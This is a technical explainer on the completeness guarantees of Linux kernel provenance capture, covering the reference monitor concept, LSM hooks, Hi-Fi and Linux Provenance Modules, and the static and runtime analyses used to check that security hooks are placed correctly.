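# Completeness guarantees of provenance capture by reference monitor

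## What it means for a provenance record to be complete

A provenance record is a log of how data moved through a computer. It lists which programs read which files, what they wrote, and what they sent to other programs or over the network. People use it to work out afterwards what a program did. The program may be a web server that an intruder took over, a scientific workflow that somebody wants to repeat, or an AI agent with permission to run commands.

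A provenance record is of little use if the one event that matters is missing. Two Linux systems, Hi-Fi (2012) and Linux Provenance Modules (2015), were designed to rule out such omissions by capturing events the way a reference monitor, a security concept from 1972, controls access to data. How far they succeed depends on how Linux moves data and on which of several meanings "complete" has.

### Processes, files and the kernel

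Linux separates the kernel, the core program that controls the disks, memory and network cards, from user space, where all other software runs as processes. A process is a running program with its own region of memory. It cannot ordinarily reach the disk or another process's memory directly. To read a file, it makes a system call, which switches the processor into the kernel. The kernel fetches the data, copies it into the process's memory and returns control to the process.

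Data sits in containers, such as files, the memory of a process, pipes and sockets. A pipe is a queue inside the kernel that one process writes to and another reads from. A socket is the endpoint of a connection, often to another machine. An information flow is the copying of data from one container to another.

Take the command `head file | wc`, which Georget, Jaume and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying the Reliability of Operating System-Level Information Flow Control in Linux*, use as an illustration. The program `head` reads the first lines of a file and writes them into a pipe, and `wc` reads them from the pipe and counts them. As a graph, with arrows in the direction the data travels:

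`file → head → pipe → wc`

Published provenance graphs usually draw the arrows the other way, from a result back to what it depends on. They also contain more nodes than this one, because a process that both reads and writes the same file would otherwise create a loop, with each depending on the other. The usual remedy, which Pasquier, Han and colleagues (2018) describe in *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance*, is to add a node for a new version of an object whenever data flows into it. Because the versions encode the order of events, an error in that order makes the recorded dependencies wrong.

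### One missing edge

Investigators use a backward trace to follow the graph's edges from something suspicious to its causes, and a forward trace to follow them from a cause to everything it affected. *Hi-Fi* (Pohly et al., 2012) gives the example of an administrator, Alice, whose web server has begun to make odd outgoing connections. She traces one connection back through the process that opened it to a compromised thread in the web server. She then traces forward from that thread and finds that the intruder has also replaced the program that runs the site's scripts.

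If the edge `head → pipe` is deleted from the small graph, a backward trace from `wc` stops at the pipe, so the file no longer appears among the sources of what `wc` counted. A forward trace from the file stops at `head`, so the pipe and `wc` appear unaffected by it. The share of entries lost does not indicate the damage, because one gap among a million correct edges can make the one trace that someone needs wrong. If other processes have also written to the pipe, nothing in the remaining graph shows where the edge is missing.

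A gap in the record does more harm when software acts on it immediately. In *Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel*, which introduced Linux Provenance Modules, Bates, Tian and colleagues built a file-transfer program that checks a file's ancestry before sending it and blocks the transfer if any ancestor is a sensitive file. If the edge linking the file to a sensitive ancestor is missing, the program sends the file.

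Pohly and colleagues require a provenance record to be "complete and faithful to actual events", a property they call fidelity, because a spurious entry could implicate an innocent process, just as a missing entry could hide a guilty one.

### The reference monitor

The idea of a reference monitor comes from a study for the US Air Force. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported a panel's conclusions about computers that people with different security clearances had to share. The panel worried most about a malicious user with a legitimate account who can run his own programs. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do.

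Anderson reserved "reference monitor" for the concept and called the hardware and software that implement it the "reference validation mechanism". The mechanism must be "tamper proof", must "always be invoked" (which later writers call complete mediation), and must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" whose completeness can be assured. In this list, "completeness" therefore describes the testing, not the checking of accesses.

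Anderson's requirements conflict with each other, as he showed with the HIS 635 computer. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own memory, but the machine suspended that check while most of its operating system, GCOS III, ran on the user's behalf, so the mechanism was not always invoked. Counting GCOS III as part of the mechanism would answer this objection, but with its supporting software it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. Linux has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Code anywhere in the kernel can alter kernel memory, including the memory of a monitor that runs there, so Bates and colleagues assume that the whole kernel is trustworthy when installed. A monitor inside Linux therefore meets Anderson's requirement of smallness less convincingly than his others.

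*Towards a Secure and Efficient System for End-to-End Provenance* (McDaniel, Butler and colleagues, 2010) adapts the reference monitor concept from deciding on accesses to recording them, and calls the result a "provenance monitor". Each requirement for a reference monitor changes somewhat in this adaptation.

For a provenance recorder, complete mediation requires that every event that belongs in the record appears there. McDaniel and colleagues let each application decide which operations are relevant, so any claim of completeness is relative to a list. Bates, Butler and Moyer, in *The Case for Provenance as a First Class Citizen*, treat complete observation of events as a subset of complete mediation, because a recorder does not need to permit or refuse anything. That seems right for a single access but doubtful for a history, because an access controller can check each request separately,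 whereas a recorder's entries have to form the correct chain.

The recorder must also leave out requests that a later check refuses, because those operations never happened. CamFlow, the system that Pasquier, Han and colleagues describe in *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture*, therefore runs its code after all other security modules have approved the request. Linux Provenance Modules follows the same order, but it still refuses an operation in one case, when it fails to generate an entry for it.

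An access decision takes only an instant, but a provenance record must be protected from tampering until somebody reads it, perhaps months later. Bates and colleagues define the trusted computing base, meaning the components that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold, to include the user-space program that collects entries and the storage behind it.

Of the three properties, verifiability changes least. Pohly and colleagues say it gives confidence in the other two. They left the more complicated work, such as removing loops from the graph, to software outside the kernel.

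### Hooks in the kernel

Both systems take their events from places in the kernel that other people chose for another purpose. In 2001 the US National Security Agency presented its access-control system, SELinux, to the Linux kernel developers. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, preferred a general framework that could support different security systems. The result was Linux Security Modules (LSM), which Wright, Cowan and colleagues describe in *Linux Security Modules* (2002).

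An LSM hook is a function call in the kernel's code, placed just before the kernel accesses one of its internal objects. The call identifies the operation and the object to a security module, which allows or denies the operation. When a process opens a file, the kernel first finds the file's inode (its internal structure for a file, pipe or socket), checks for errors and applies the ordinary permission rules. If these checks pass, it calls the hook, and it accesses the inode only if the module allows it. Other hooks guard network packets, message queues, shared memory and the start of new programs.

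Wright and colleagues decided against putting the monitor at the entrance, where system calls arrive, partly because of races. That placement would have been easier, since a module could overwrite entries in the kernel's system call table without changing the rest of the kernel. But when a process opens a file, it passes the kernel a name stored as a string in the process's own memory. A monitor at the entrance might read `notes.txt`, and a second thread of the same process could then change the string to `payroll.csv` before the kernel reads it, so the log would record the wrong file. The hook avoids this race because the kernel has already turned the name into an inode and passes that same inode to the module. A monitor at the entrance would also have to repeat the kernel's own lookup.

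Another reason was that the meaning of a system call's arguments depends on the state of the kernel, and much of that state becomes available only as the call proceeds. Wright and colleagues found that even the kernel's general permission check was a poor place to control file creation, because it lacks the new file's name and access mode, so they put a separate hook further along the path.

Pohly and colleagues further object that a provenance log taken at the system-call entrance misses the kernel's own actions, because the kernel does not make system calls. When somebody runs a script, for example, the kernel itself starts the interpreter, and the log lacks that step. A hook at the object records the access whether a process or the kernel starts it.

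If the ordinary permission rules refuse a request, the kernel usually returns an error without reaching the hook. *SoK*, a 2023 survey of research on system auditing by Inam, Chen and colleagues, points out that capture at the hooks therefore cannot reliably record failed attempts, whereas Linux's standard audit subsystem can, because it works at the system-call interface. A record captured at the hooks could hold every flow of data and still omit a program's failed attempt to access the password file.

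The designers of LSM intended it only for access control, not as a recorder, and noted that it would support only some forms of auditing. It was initially unclear whether the hooks were in all the places they were needed. According to lecture slides from a security course at UC Riverside, *Linux Security Modules* (2025), someone asked Crispin Cowan, one of the lead developers, how they knew that mediation was complete, and he replied, "We don't". Researchers have analysed the hook placement several times since.

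### Three properties under one word

The builders of a provenance system may mean any of three things when they call its record complete. Hook coverage means that every path through the kernel's code that can move data between containers passes a hook. Georget and colleagues make this the precondition for correct tracking, since a flow on a path without a hook goes unrecorded. Flow coverage means that every flow that took place on a particular run, direct or through intermediaries, can be inferred from the events the monitor captured. Log retention means that every event captured at a hook reaches storage unaltered.

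The command `head file | wc` is enough to distinguish them. The shell starts both programs at about the same time, and `head` doesn't necessarily run first. Suppose `wc` runs first.

| Step | What happens | Flow reported at the hook | Data that moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `wc` starts to read from the pipe, finds it empty and waits | `pipe → wc` | none |
| 2 | `head` reads the file | `file → head` | the text, into `head` |
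| 3 | `head` writes to the pipe | `head → pipe` | the first lines, into the pipe |
| 4 | `wc` wakes and completes its read | none | the lines, into `wc` |

Each of the direct flows passed a hook, so hook coverage holds. But the report of `wc` reading from the pipe arrives before any report of `head` writing to it. A tracker that treats the order of arrival as the order of events misses the flow of the file's text to `wc`, so flow coverage fails.

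This happens in practice. *Information Flow Tracking for Linux Handling Concurrent System Calls and Shared Memory* (Georget, Jaume and colleagues, 2017) describes a one-line shell command with the same structure that copied a file without its label under KBlare, a Linux tracker that attaches labels to containers and passes them along with each flow. KBlare does not draw graphs, but a graph whose versions were numbered in the order of the hook reports would have the same gap, because the edge from `wc` would lead back to the pipe's earlier, empty version.

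In another run of the command, `head` finishes writing before `wc` reads. The hooks report `file → head`, `head → pipe` and `pipe → wc` in the right order, and flow coverage holds. The monitor places the three events in a kernel buffer, and a user-space program copies them to disk. If that program falls behind and the buffer discards the second event, or if an intruder with administrator rights later deletes that event from the file, log retention fails even though the hooks and the tracking worked. The investigator is left with the same broken graph as before and may be unable to tell whether the kernel lacked a hook, the tracker got the order wrong or somebody edited the log. Perfect storage would not fix a missing hook or a wrong order either, because it preserves the capture with its faults.

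### Complete, sound and over-approximate

A monitor cannot always determine whether a flow happened, only that it could have. For example, once a process has mapped a file into its memory, it can read and write the contents without any further system call. The safe response is to over-approximate by recording every possible flow, even though some of them did not happen. Every system that treats a process as a black box does this. If a process has read 500 files and then sends a message, the record must list all 500 as possible sources of the message, even if the process copied only one line from one of them. Inam and colleagues discuss this result as "dependency explosion". A backward trace through a few long-running processes can lead to much of the machine.

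Provenance researchers and researchers who study flow tracking formally use "complete" to mean different things. Let *A* be the set of flows that actually happened, each a pair of source and destination, and *R* the set of flows that the record implies. Provenance researchers call a record complete if it misses no flow, so that *A* ⊆ *R*; Bates and colleagues use the word "gapless". In the formal work, the same condition is called soundness. Georget and colleagues prove that their tracker is sound and, separately, that it is complete, by which they mean that each pair in *R* would occur in at least one execution consistent with the events at the hooks. A record with a flow from every container to every other is therefore complete in the provenance sense, but in the formal sense it is sound and usually far from complete.

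Completeness in the formal sense means that the tracker, given what the hooks reported, had no grounds to exclude any flow in *R*. Some of those flows may still not have taken place. Requiring that each recorded flow really happened is the other half of fidelity, "faithful to actual events". Pohly and colleagues ask for both halves, but for memory-mapped files they keep the record complete by assuming that data flows whenever it can, and some of the resulting entries will be the spurious kind they warn against.

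## Hi-Fi (2012), provenance captured at the kernel's security hooks

Hi-Fi is a Linux security module that records operations instead of permitting or refusing them. Pohly and colleagues built it at Pennsylvania State University and the University of Oregon, and they derive its fidelity from Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor. A tamperproof recorder will not produce spurious or inaccurate entries, and one that handles every access, whether a program or the kernel starts it, will include every legitimate event. If the recorder is also simple enough to verify, its users can be certain of both.

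Tamper resistance is not enough for this derivation. It stops an intruder from inserting false entries, but a recorder that no one has tampered with can still produce them by design, as Hi-Fi does under its rule for memory-mapped files. Pohly and colleagues also do not verify Hi-Fi itself. They rely on other researchers' repeated analyses of where the LSM hooks are placed, and on keeping their own code simple. Bates and colleagues, who later ported Hi-Fi to their own framework, counted 1,566 lines of code.

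### Capture at other layers

Most earlier systems recorded system calls. *Layering in Provenance Systems* (Muniswamy-Reddy, Braun and colleagues) describes PASSv2, a Harvard system that intercepts ten of them. These calls cover running programs, creating and ending processes, opening, reading, writing and mapping files, and creating pipes. None is specific to sending or receiving messages on a socket.

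PASSv2 was meant to explain where files came from. It keeps the history of processes and pipes in memory and, by default, writes the history of a process or pipe to disk only when it becomes an ancestor of a stored file. If the intruder on Alice's web server left a background process that contacted a remote machine but never wrote a file, PASSv2 might store nothing about that process. According to *Collecting Provenance via the Xen Hypervisor*, PASS also had difficulty collecting provenance on the root volume, especially early in the boot, because it stored its records in a file system layered on top of another.

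In *Forensix*, Goel, Feng and colleagues (2005) argued for completeness at the system-call layer. They reasoned that an attack on a correctly built system can succeed only through system calls that its processes make, so a log of all these calls should be enough to reconstruct any attack. The argument covers the causes of an attack better than its effects, because an investigator has to infer what the kernel did in response to a call.

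Goel and colleagues also acknowledged a race condition in Forensix. Suppose one process writes to file A through a symbolic link while another process redirects the link to file B. Forensix may be unable to determine which file changed, because it lacks the exact timing of the two operations. They proposed capturing the result of the kernel's own name lookup, which would need more intrusive code, and were already adapting Forensix to log from selected places inside the kernel. Hi-Fi does this at the LSM hooks. *Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* (2018) later cited Hi-Fi for the more general objection that completeness or correctness is harder to ensure in a graph that software rebuilds from a flat audit log.

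Another option was to capture events in the file system. Story Book (Spillane, Sears and colleagues, 2009) uses FUSE, an interface that lets an ordinary program act as a Linux file system, and records every create, open, close, read and write. Pohly and colleagues accept that this layer can give a complete record of file activity, since programs and the kernel both reach files through it. But if an intruder read the password file and sent it over the network, the record would include the read but not the send. Spillane and colleagues listed network operation among the workloads that Story Book did not yet handle.

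The LSM hooks lie between these layers and the hardware. They could not sit much lower because the kernel has already discarded a file's path name by the time a request reaches the device interface, as *Linux Security Module Framework* (2002) explains. However, Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002) point out in *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* that hooks inside the kernel are harder to verify than interception at the system-call interface, because someone must show that their placement covers every sensitive operation.

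### Collector, log and handler

Hi-Fi has a collector, a log and a handler. The collector is the security module. When a hook fires, it gathers the details from the kernel and writes one or more entries to the log. The log is a fixed-size buffer in kernel memory that appears to user space as a file. The handler is an ordinary program that reads this file and stores the entries. In the experiments it copied them to disk, but an administrator like Alice could use a short script to send them to another machine.

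Each entry describes one action on one kernel object. For example, the entry for starting a kernel build lists the action (execute), the actor (credential 508), the program file (inode 982 on the root file system), the arguments and the environment variables.

Pohly and colleagues represent each actor by a credential, the kernel structure that holds the user and group on whose behalf something runs. LSM passes credentials to its hooks instead of process numbers because the kernel can also act without a process. A credential can represent an individual actor because the kernel creates a new one whenever a process forks or changes user. They treat whatever happens inside a process as a black box.

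| Kernel object | Hooks | What Hi-Fi records | How the log identifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | 4 | creation, deletion, change of user | a small integer, reused after deletion |
| Program | 2 | execution, with arguments and environment | as for its file |
| Inode | 8 | creation, deletion, linking, renaming, attribute changes, permission checks | the file system's identifier plus the inode number |
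| Open file, including pipes | 2 | reads, writes, memory mappings | as for an inode |
| Socket | 6 | sends and receives | a random number for each boot plus a counter |
| Message queue | 2 | sends and receives | a small integer for each message |
| Shared memory | 1 | attachment to a process | as for an inode |

The identifiers matter because a wrong match between two log entries creates a false edge or hides a real one. Files outlive a boot and can travel between machines on a USB drive, so Hi-Fi identifies them by numbers that stay with the file system. It identifies credentials by small integers, which the kernel can reuse after a credential is deleted, so anyone reading the log needs the creation and deletion entries to tell the old credential from the new one. PASSv2 avoids reuse by never recycling its object numbers, and Goel and colleagues avoided it by combining each process number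 with the process's start time.

In *Linux Provenance Modules*, Bates, Butler and Moyer (2014) objected that Hi-Fi used just 25 of LSM's 170 hooks. The hooks in the table total 25, but Hi-Fi added three of them, so 22 came from LSM. Many LSM hooks guard operations that move no data, so a low count does not prove that flows are missing. The unused hooks still have to be shown to be irrelevant, and at least one is not. LSM has a hook for `ptrace`, the debugging interface through which one process can read and write another's memory, and Hi-Fi's list omits it. One of the attacks that Goel and colleagues ran against Forensix used `ptrace` to take over a privileged program. Hi-Fi would not record the edge from the attacking process to that program.

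### A queue as an intermediate file

A pipe can have several writers and readers, so a single edge from one process to another cannot describe it. Hi-Fi instead treats the pipe's queue as a file that one process writes and another reads. A message queue works similarly, except that messages may leave it in a different order than they arrived. Hi-Fi numbers each message separately, so the log shows which process received it.

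They treat a socket's receive queue as an intermediate file too, even when it is on another machine. Suppose process A on one host sends data to process B on another:

1. The sending host logs that A wrote to queue Q.
2. The packet crosses the network, and the receiving host either adds it to Q or drops it.
3. When B receives the data, the receiving host logs that B read from Q.

If the network drops the packet, the logs contain a send with no matching receipt, and no data has reached B. Both hosts need the same name for Q so that the two entries match, so the sender chooses the name and puts it in the packet's IP options field. Code in the network layer of each host adds and reads these names. A host without Hi-Fi can still communicate normally, and data from it appears in the log as coming from an unknown source.

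### The hooks that Hi-Fi added

An access check has to come before the operation it guards, so LSM's hook for receiving a message fires when a process requests one. At that point, the message may not have arrived or even been sent. A recorder using this hook could therefore log the receipt before the send, but reconstructing the flow requires every send to come before its receipts. Pohly and colleagues added a hook, `socket_post_recvmsg`, that fires after the message arrives and before the kernel hands it to the process.

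Hi-Fi did not solve the same problem for pipes. A read from a pipe triggers the ordinary file hook before the data moves, and Hi-Fi has no hook that fires afterwards. For the command `head file | wc`, the log can therefore show `wc` reading the pipe before `head` writes to it. Hi-Fi also kept no version numbers for files. Bates and colleagues found that a user-space program could not reconstruct them accurately afterwards, because of races between kernel events. An investigator could compensate by assuming that a read may have received data from a write logged later, but Pohly and colleagues give such a conservative rule only for mapped memory.

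UDP, a network protocol that sends independent packets called datagrams without a connection, needed two more hooks. Each datagram needs its own identifier, and the hook has to run while the kernel is working for the sending or receiving process so that the process can be identified in the log. LSM's only hook for individual datagrams ran when a packet arrived from the network, before any process had asked for it, and the other hooks applied to whole sockets.

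Several processes can add data to the same datagram before it is sent, and several processes that share a socket can read the same datagram. Pohly and colleagues placed one hook in the function that appends data to an outgoing datagram and another in the function that takes the next datagram from the receive queue. Each hook fires once for every process involved.

TCP, which does set up connections, required no further hooks, but its socket labels need careful handling. A server listens on one socket and creates another for each connection it accepts. The first reply the client gets carries the listening socket's label. Hi-Fi has to discard that label and wait for the accepted connection's label, or the client's later sends would point to the wrong queue. The prototype supported only TCP and UDP. According to the paper, similar techniques should work for the remaining Internet protocols,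 including SCTP and raw sockets.

These additions weaken the argument from earlier analyses of LSM, which could not have covered the hooks that Hi-Fi added. Those analyses also concerned only whether an authorization hook precedes each sensitive operation, and a hook placed correctly for an access check may still fire at the wrong time for recording provenance.

### Gaps at startup, at shutdown and on disk

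Pohly and colleagues describe Hi-Fi as the first system able to collect a complete record from early kernel initialization through shutdown. But its design leaves several parts of that record missing or artificial, and most of the evidence for this comes from their own account.

The kernel starts its security modules before the subsystem that manages files, so Hi-Fi's log, which is a kind of file, cannot exist yet when the first events occur. The collector holds these events in a temporary one-kilobyte buffer and copies them into the log later. One kilobyte was enough for the events observed in the paper's own kernel, but a kernel with a busier startup might need more. Hi-Fi does not record anything that happens before its security module starts.

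At shutdown, Linux terminates processes in no particular order, so the handler may stop while others are still running. Hi-Fi changes the shutdown script to run the handler once more after all other processes have ended, just before the system unmounts its disks. This run saves the remaining entries but misses any events that occur during the unmounting.

Files that existed before capture began have no history in the log. A utility called `pbang`, for "provenance Big Bang", walks the file system and writes entries for each file's creation, attributes and names, as if the file had just appeared. Entries for later events can then refer to these, and an investigator can reconstruct the directory tree. A backward trace that reaches such a file still ends there, because `pbang` cannot recover who wrote the file's contents.

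Even a new disk needs this treatment. The program that formats it, `mkfs`, creates the root directory by writing directly to the device, so the hooks for creating files never fire. The authors therefore run `pbang` immediately after `mkfs`. Any program with permission to write to the raw device can bypass the file hooks in the same way. Hi-Fi records writes to device files, so the log would contain an entry for the device, but nothing linking it to the file that changed. To be safe, an investigator would have to treat every file on the disk as possibly affected.

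Hi-Fi records little of what the handler does. In early prototypes, an idle machine produced log entries endlessly, because each time the handler read the log, the collector recorded the read, and the handler then had to read that entry too. Hi-Fi therefore marks the handler's program file as "provenance-opaque", so the collector records only the handler's significant changes to the file system. The handler is not fully exempt, because if it moved files unrecorded, it would be impossible to reconstruct the file system accurately.

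Any process that the handler starts inherits the mark, which allows the handler to be a shell script. An intruder who took over the handler could then read files and send them elsewhere, and the collector would treat this as routine log handling. Linux prevents ordinary users from changing the attribute that carries the mark, but by default an administrator can set it on any program.

### Malware on three virtual machines

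To test whether the record was useful, Pohly and colleagues built a malware generator and ran Hi-Fi on three virtual machines, A, B and C. They attacked a vulnerable network service on B from A, and the malware then spread to C by itself. They took the malware's behaviours from the security company Symantec's descriptions of real Linux malware. These included altering a startup script, replacing the `ps` program, scheduling a recurring job, adding an administrator account, opening a remote shell and stealing the password file. One test created a C header file, `stdio.h`, in a directory that the compiler searches early by default, so that it would affect programs later compiled on the machine. A final test simulated a complete worm, Adore.

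Every behaviour appeared in the logs in some form. Each could be found by filtering for the vulnerable service and its descendants, then reading the remaining entries. The combined logs of the three machines also showed the malware passing from A to B and from B to C.

When the malware stole the password file, the log showed a process reading `/etc/shadow` and then sending data to a socket. This is consistent with theft, but Hi-Fi treats the process as a black box, so the log would look the same if the process had sent something else. During the remote-shell session, the log marked incoming commands as "unknown" because the attacker's machine was not running a trusted copy of Hi-Fi. The original Hi-Fi also did not record the network address, because a dishonest host could forge it. Bates and colleagues found the packet identifiers impossible to interpret without addresses, so they added addresses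 to the log in their port of Hi-Fi.

These tests support the claim that Hi-Fi is useful for forensics, which was their stated purpose. They provide little evidence of completeness, because the authors knew which behaviours to look for and chose ones that use common operations such as writing files, starting programs and sending data. None of the behaviours they describe passes data through a message queue or a shared memory segment, so the reported results would have been the same if Hi-Fi had lacked its hooks for both. A test of completeness would also have to exercise the unusual paths through the kernel and compare the log with an independent record of which data moved. Fidelity also requires that the log contain no spurious entries, which the experiment did not measure.

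In the Hi-Fi paper's measurements, recording slowed the system only slightly. On Linux 3.2.13, a kernel build took 110 seconds with Hi-Fi and 107 without, a reported overhead of 2.8%, and a benchmark of disk transactions showed no change. Among individual system calls, the largest increase was for reading, from 13.7 to 14.6 microseconds, or 6.2%.

That last percentage probably understates the slowdown for a small read, because the authors timed the calls with `strace`, which interrupts a program at every system call and so lengthens the baseline. Bates and colleagues, using a different benchmark and other hardware, measured minimal reads and writes at 0.21 microseconds on an unmodified kernel and 0.32 with their extended port of Hi-Fi, an increase of 52%. Compiling the kernel took only 2.7% longer in their tests, which suggests that the overhead matters little unless a program makes very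 many small calls.

### Which attackers the guarantee covers

Pohly and colleagues treat any way of compromising the record's fidelity during collection as a threat. They state that Hi-Fi withstands any compromise of user space, including programs that run as administrator. They concede that an attacker who compromises the kernel can alter the collector, and that only entries already in protected storage then remain reliable. They suggest using a disk that keeps old versions out of the machine's reach, or one that allows each block to be written only once. *A Hypervisor Level Provenance System to Reconstruct Attack Story* (2018) moves capture into the hypervisor, the software beneath a virtual machine's kernel, to counter kernel malware.

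On the network, Hi-Fi guarantees only that incoming data is recorded accurately. It does not protect the labels in transit, so an attacker between two hosts can strip them from packets and break the link between the hosts' logs. To prevent this, the paper recommends a standard encryption and authentication protocol such as IPsec.

Bates and colleagues dispute the claim about user space. The handler and its files are outside the kernel, and Hi-Fi does not protect them, so an attacker who controls any process running as administrator can subvert the recording. The disagreement depends partly on where collection ends. The collector may keep writing correct entries to the kernel buffer while the attacker stops the handler or edits the stored file. If Alice's handler has already sent some entries to an append-only server, those entries survive.

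However, an administrator on an ordinary Linux system can also load new code into the kernel, so an attacker who compromises user space can go on to compromise the kernel, which Hi-Fi does not claim to withstand. A mandatory access control policy, such as one enforced by SELinux, can restrict even administrators. At the time, Linux could not run SELinux and Hi-Fi together without a third-party patch, because both were security modules and the kernel accepted only one.

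## Linux Provenance Modules (2015), completeness inherited from verified hooks

Linux Provenance Modules (LPM) avoids the conflict between Hi-Fi and SELinux by giving provenance its own set of hooks. Bates and colleagues added these next to the existing LSM hooks in a Red Hat 2.6.32 kernel. An administrator can therefore run SELinux and a provenance module at the same time, and can use SELinux to protect the program that stores the record. Bates and colleagues wrote a 135-line policy module for this protection.

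Bates and colleagues argue that LPM inherits a formal assurance of completeness from earlier analyses of LSM. Pohly and colleagues had made a weaker claim, treating those analyses as a reason for confidence. If Bates and colleagues are right, LPM's hook coverage is guaranteed without a new proof.

### A second hook behind each security hook

An LPM hook is a function call directly below an LSM hook. When a process opens a file and the security module allows it, the kernel calls the LPM hook, and the provenance module writes its entry before the kernel accesses the inode. LPM has over 170 of these hooks, one for each LSM hook. In their 2014 report, Bates and colleagues list them by kernel object, including 38 for inodes, 35 for sockets, 30 for processes and 5 for shared memory. The hooks do nothing until a provenance module registers to use them.

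Bates and colleagues first considered an experimental patch that let several LSM modules run side by side. They rejected it because nobody had settled what the kernel should do when two modules disagree. A provenance module in such a stack could also record requests that another module then refused.

An LPM entry shows that the kernel authorized an operation, but not that the operation succeeded, because the hook runs after authorization and before the operation itself. The 2014 report prints `vfs_readdir`, the kernel function that reads a directory, with the LPM hook added. After the hook runs, the kernel still has to acquire a lock and check that nobody has deleted the directory. If either step fails, the function returns without reading anything, but the module has already recorded a read. Such entries make the record less faithful but not less complete.

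### The argument for completeness

The argument that Bates and colleagues give has four premises:

1. Whole-system provenance is a complete description of how users' processes interact with "controlled data types", a set of kernel data structures that includes files and messages.
2. Every interaction with a controlled data type is a security-sensitive operation.
3. An LSM hook comes before every security-sensitive operation.
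4. An LPM hook comes directly after every LSM hook.

"Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel" concludes that an LPM hook lies on every path to an interaction with a controlled data type, and that LPM can therefore collect complete provenance. The first claim, which amounts to hook coverage, follows from the premises. The second also requires assuming that a hook before an operation gives the module enough information to record the resulting flow of data.

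The LPM paper supports the claim that an LSM hook precedes every sensitive operation by stating that LSM's complete mediation "has been formally verified" and citing two 2002 papers by IBM researchers. It also states that "we have not conducted an independent formal verification of LPM". The formal part of the assurance therefore rests on the work on LSM. The claim that every LSM hook has an LPM hook behind it depends on the patch having been written correctly, although a script could check this by comparing the two sets of calls.

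### Controlled data types

The term comes from *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement* (2002), one of the two IBM papers. The kernel has too many data structures for anyone to check access to each, so Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger looked for a smaller set through which programs reach all the others. They chose twelve: files, inodes, superblocks (which describe whole file systems), processes, kernel modules, network devices, sockets, packet buffers, messages, message queues, semaphores and shared memory.

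Guarding these structures protects the rest of the kernel's data only if no path to that data bypasses them. Zhang and colleagues treat bugs that open such a path as outside the scope of their paper. In the other IBM paper, Edwards and colleagues explain that the kernel's design routes access through these structures, but add, "we have not explicitly validated this".

Bates and colleagues attribute their list to Zhang and colleagues, but it has only eight entries and omits processes, kernel modules, network devices and sockets. They adopted it after comparing four earlier provenance systems, including PASS and Hi-Fi, and concluded that it covers every object those systems track.

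In LPM's definition, processes act on controlled data types but are not one of those types. If one process uses the debugging interface `ptrace` to copy data out of another's memory, the data does not pass through any of the eight types, so a record could omit this flow and still satisfy the definition.

LPM has a counterpart to LSM's `ptrace` hook that can observe the operation, but a module has to use it. Provmon, the module that Bates and colleagues tested, is an extended port of Hi-Fi. Hi-Fi did not use the `ptrace` hook, and the extensions they describe add no new kinds of operation. The argument for completeness therefore applies to what LPM makes available to a module, and Provmon may record less.

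### Checking the hooks with type qualifiers

In the C language, a programmer can attach a qualifier such as `const` to a variable, and the compiler then rejects code that tries to change it. CQUAL, a tool that analyses C programs without running them, lets its users define qualifiers of their own. Zhang and colleagues defined two, `unchecked` and `checked`, and applied them to the kernel's source code as follows:

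1. A local variable that refers to a controlled object starts as `unchecked`.
2. If a function reads or writes a field of a controlled object that it receives as a parameter, that parameter must be `checked`.
3. A call to an LSM hook changes the object it authorizes from `unchecked` to `checked`.

CQUAL follows each object from function to function and reports a type error wherever an `unchecked` object can reach a function that requires a `checked` one. Each error means that some path through the code may lack a hook. The method also covers paths that tests would not run. Because the kernel is too large to label by hand, Zhang and colleagues modified the GCC compiler to find the relevant variables and wrote scripts to insert the qualifiers.

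Zhang and colleagues analysed the file system, memory management, networking and communication between processes in Linux 2.4.9 with the LSM patch of September 2001. CQUAL reported 524 type errors, most of them false alarms. Many came from functions such as `iput`, which lowers an inode's reference count and needs no authorization. They identified these "safe" functions by hand and excluded them, which left 126 errors.

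They demonstrated an attack based on one of the errors. A process opens its own file and a target file, then asks the kernel to lock its own file. The kernel looks up the file by its descriptor, the number the process uses to refer to an open file, and the LSM hook approves the lock. A second thread then makes the same descriptor refer to the target. The kernel looks up the descriptor again and locks the target, which no hook has approved. A provenance module at that hook would have recorded the wrong file. LSM's designers had put their hooks inside the kernel partly to prevent such races, but here the kernel passed along the descriptor instead of the file it had already found. A patch fixed the problem.

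Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can miss errors. It ignores global variables, which account for less than 2% of controlled objects. It can also fail when a function takes a variable that has already passed a hook and points it at a different object, reached through a field of another structure. CQUAL then wrongly treats the new object as `checked`. They knew of a remedy but had not yet implemented it.

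### Checking the hooks on a running kernel

Edwards and colleagues looked for missing hooks in a running kernel. They modified GCC so that the kernel would log every access to a field of a controlled structure, and they also logged every authorization. They assumed most hooks were in the right place, so inconsistencies would point to mistakes. If one system call changes a field after an authorization and another changes the same field without one, the second call needs examining.

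They ran this kernel, Linux 2.4.16 with the LSM patch of December 2001, under a mixture of benchmarks, a vulnerability scanner, a kernel compilation, ordinary use and test programs of their own. They found four kinds of gap:

- An old 16-bit version of the call that sets a process's groups had no hook, although the current version did.
- A process could change which process receives signals about activity on a file, because only one of several ways to do so had the required hook.
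- A process could choose which signal the kernel sends, again without authorization.
- The hook for reading a file did not run when a process read the file through a memory mapping.

LSM's developers fixed the first three gaps but left the last, deciding instead that a file must not be memory-mapped if every read of it needs authorization. That rule is workable for access control, but it does not help a recorder on a system where programs map files freely. The remaining gap mattered most for provenance, because none of the repaired ones involved copying data between containers.

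This analysis had limited coverage. LMBench, the main benchmark, runs only about 20% of the kernel's code, and the kernel logged only one system call in twenty so that the disk could keep up. Edwards and colleagues analysed only the file system in detail and made a first pass over process operations. A hook that is missing on every path also produces no inconsistency, so someone would have to notice its absence in the results.

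### Placing the hooks automatically

Bates and colleagues cite later work to support the correctness of LSM's hook placement. One of these papers, *Automatic Placement of Authorization Hooks in the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Ganapathy, Jaeger and Jha, 2005), presents TAHOE, a tool that determines where hooks should go. TAHOE takes as input a kernel without hooks and the source code of the SELinux module. It analyzes the module to find which operations each hook authorizes and the kernel to find which operations each function performs, then matches the two.

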